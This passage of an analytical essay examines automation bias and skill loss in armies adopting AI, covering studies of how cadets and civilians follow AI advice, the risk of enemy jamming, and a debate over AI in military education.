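In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries take such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them an answer that was right or wrong at random, and they could change theirs. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. But these rates include changes from wrong to right, and the participants were civilians.

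In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the first survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time when they received it, and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

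Military training may explain the difference, but so may selection or the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

The rate at which Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice, about 45% for both cadets and civilians, is probably much too high. It would suggest that soldiers distrust AI far more often than they overtrust it, but the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

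There is better evidence from medicine that professionals ignore good advice. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's mistakes, so such training may not be enough to keep officers from doing the same.

Better software could make automation bias worse. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In a hypothetical case, a system is wrong 20% of the time and its wary users catch three-quarters of the errors, so errors get through in 5% of cases. A better system is wrong only 3% of the time, but its users have stopped checking, so errors get through in 3% of cases. The trusting users let fewer errors through as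 long as the errors occur at random, but an enemy will try to cause them on the day of the attack.

### When the enemy can switch the tool off

An office worker whose software fails can usually wait for a repair, but soldiers have to keep fighting even if enemy jamming cuts off their satellite navigation, radio and link to a headquarters computer at the same time.

Suppose one staff practises planning by hand every week, and another spends that time getting better with its software. With the software running, the first gets 85 of every 100 orders out on time and the second 90. Without it, the first manages 60 and the second 40. The second staff does better overall if the software is down less than 20% of the time, so an ordinary office, whose software rarely fails, is right not to practise working without it. If the enemy keeps the software down half the time, the first staff gets out about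 73 orders on time and the second 65. The real difference in harm would be greater than these figures suggest, since an enemy will jam hardest when late orders do the most damage.

Jamming threatens some tools much more than others. Terminal guidance keeps working because it runs on the drone itself. A small language model on a laptop in a command post also keeps working, though it won't receive new reports. Unaided skill therefore matters most for navigation, communication, and any planning that depends on data from elsewhere.

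### What soldiers must still do unaided

Dorothy Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" that separates the tasks they hand to machines, the tasks that people and machines do together, and the tasks that soldiers must be able to do alone. Commanders would then train and test their soldiers accordingly. The scheme is sensible, but sorting the tasks is the hard part, and a commander who has little time for training will be tempted to put most of them in the shared category.

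The US Army is adding training in both new and old skills, which compete for the same hours. In October 2026, officials called flying drones, countering them and using ground robots "new basics" for the 2nd Cavalry Regiment (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*). Less than two months later, Sampson (2026, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*) reported a new emphasis on some of the oldest skills, such as using maps and compasses, because soldiers may lose GPS and radio. Infantry recruits now encounter drones throughout their field training, and a Small Wars Journal article on that training warns against letting drones crowd out the fundamentals.

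Military researchers are also starting to measure the problem. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a year-long study, announced in June, that uses virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids.

According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, Australian gunners let a computer work out where to aim, but someone must check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before the gun fires. The check catches errors and makes the gunners use the manual skill every time they fire. It takes a few seconds, which matters more as targets become harder to keep track of. The article also recommends exercises in which the software gives plausible but bad advice, so that officers get used to spotting its mistakes.

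### The dispute over military classrooms

James Lacey, who teaches at Marine Corps University, wants officers' schools to adopt AI without reservation. He first argued for this in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025), which gave examples of students using AI to write papers and, in one case, to predict the questions in his oral exam. By November he was telling sceptics that they had "opted for obsolescence", in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025).

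Matthew Woessner also uses AI a great deal, but thinks Lacey underrates the danger to students. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025), he compares AI to a calculator, which children should use only after they can do the sums. He wants schools to periodically test students without AI. At the Army War College, he saw students defer to a chatbot on controversial questions, though they readily challenged their classmates. He also worries that an adversary could tamper with the models that officers rely on.

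In *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, Woessner (2026) recounts Lacey's reply that officers' schools are not "grade school" and that their students can already read and write. Another contribution to the debate, in War on the Rocks, treats cheating with AI as a symptom and calls for redesigning the schools as a whole.

Lacey's reply is good for now. Today's majors and colonels learned to write and plan before language models existed, so they bring their own judgement to AI. His argument will get weaker with each class, because future majors will have used AI since their teens. Tests without AI would be easy to run and would show whether he is right.

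### Skills that armies can afford to lose

Armies have dropped many skills they no longer needed. Gunners no longer need to manage horses, and most signallers no longer need Morse code. Dropping a skill does little harm if the enemy can't easily disable whatever replaced it, or if people can relearn it quickly. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015 out of concern for attacks on GPS. The academy could do this fairly easily because the method was in books, but officers can't relearn how to coordinate a company under fire from a book in a crisis.

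AI may also help people acquire skills faster. A simulated enemy that adapts could give a captain more decisions to make in a week than large exercises do in a year, and it could jam his radios and feed him false reports while he makes them. Nobody knows yet how much of the skill gained this way would carry over to real fighting.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players made better decisions after AI surpassed them, partly because they tried more new moves. But Go professionals study with AI and compete without it, so they have to keep the skill themselves. An army that trained its officers with AI and regularly tested them without it might get the same benefit, and would find out early if their skills were slipping.
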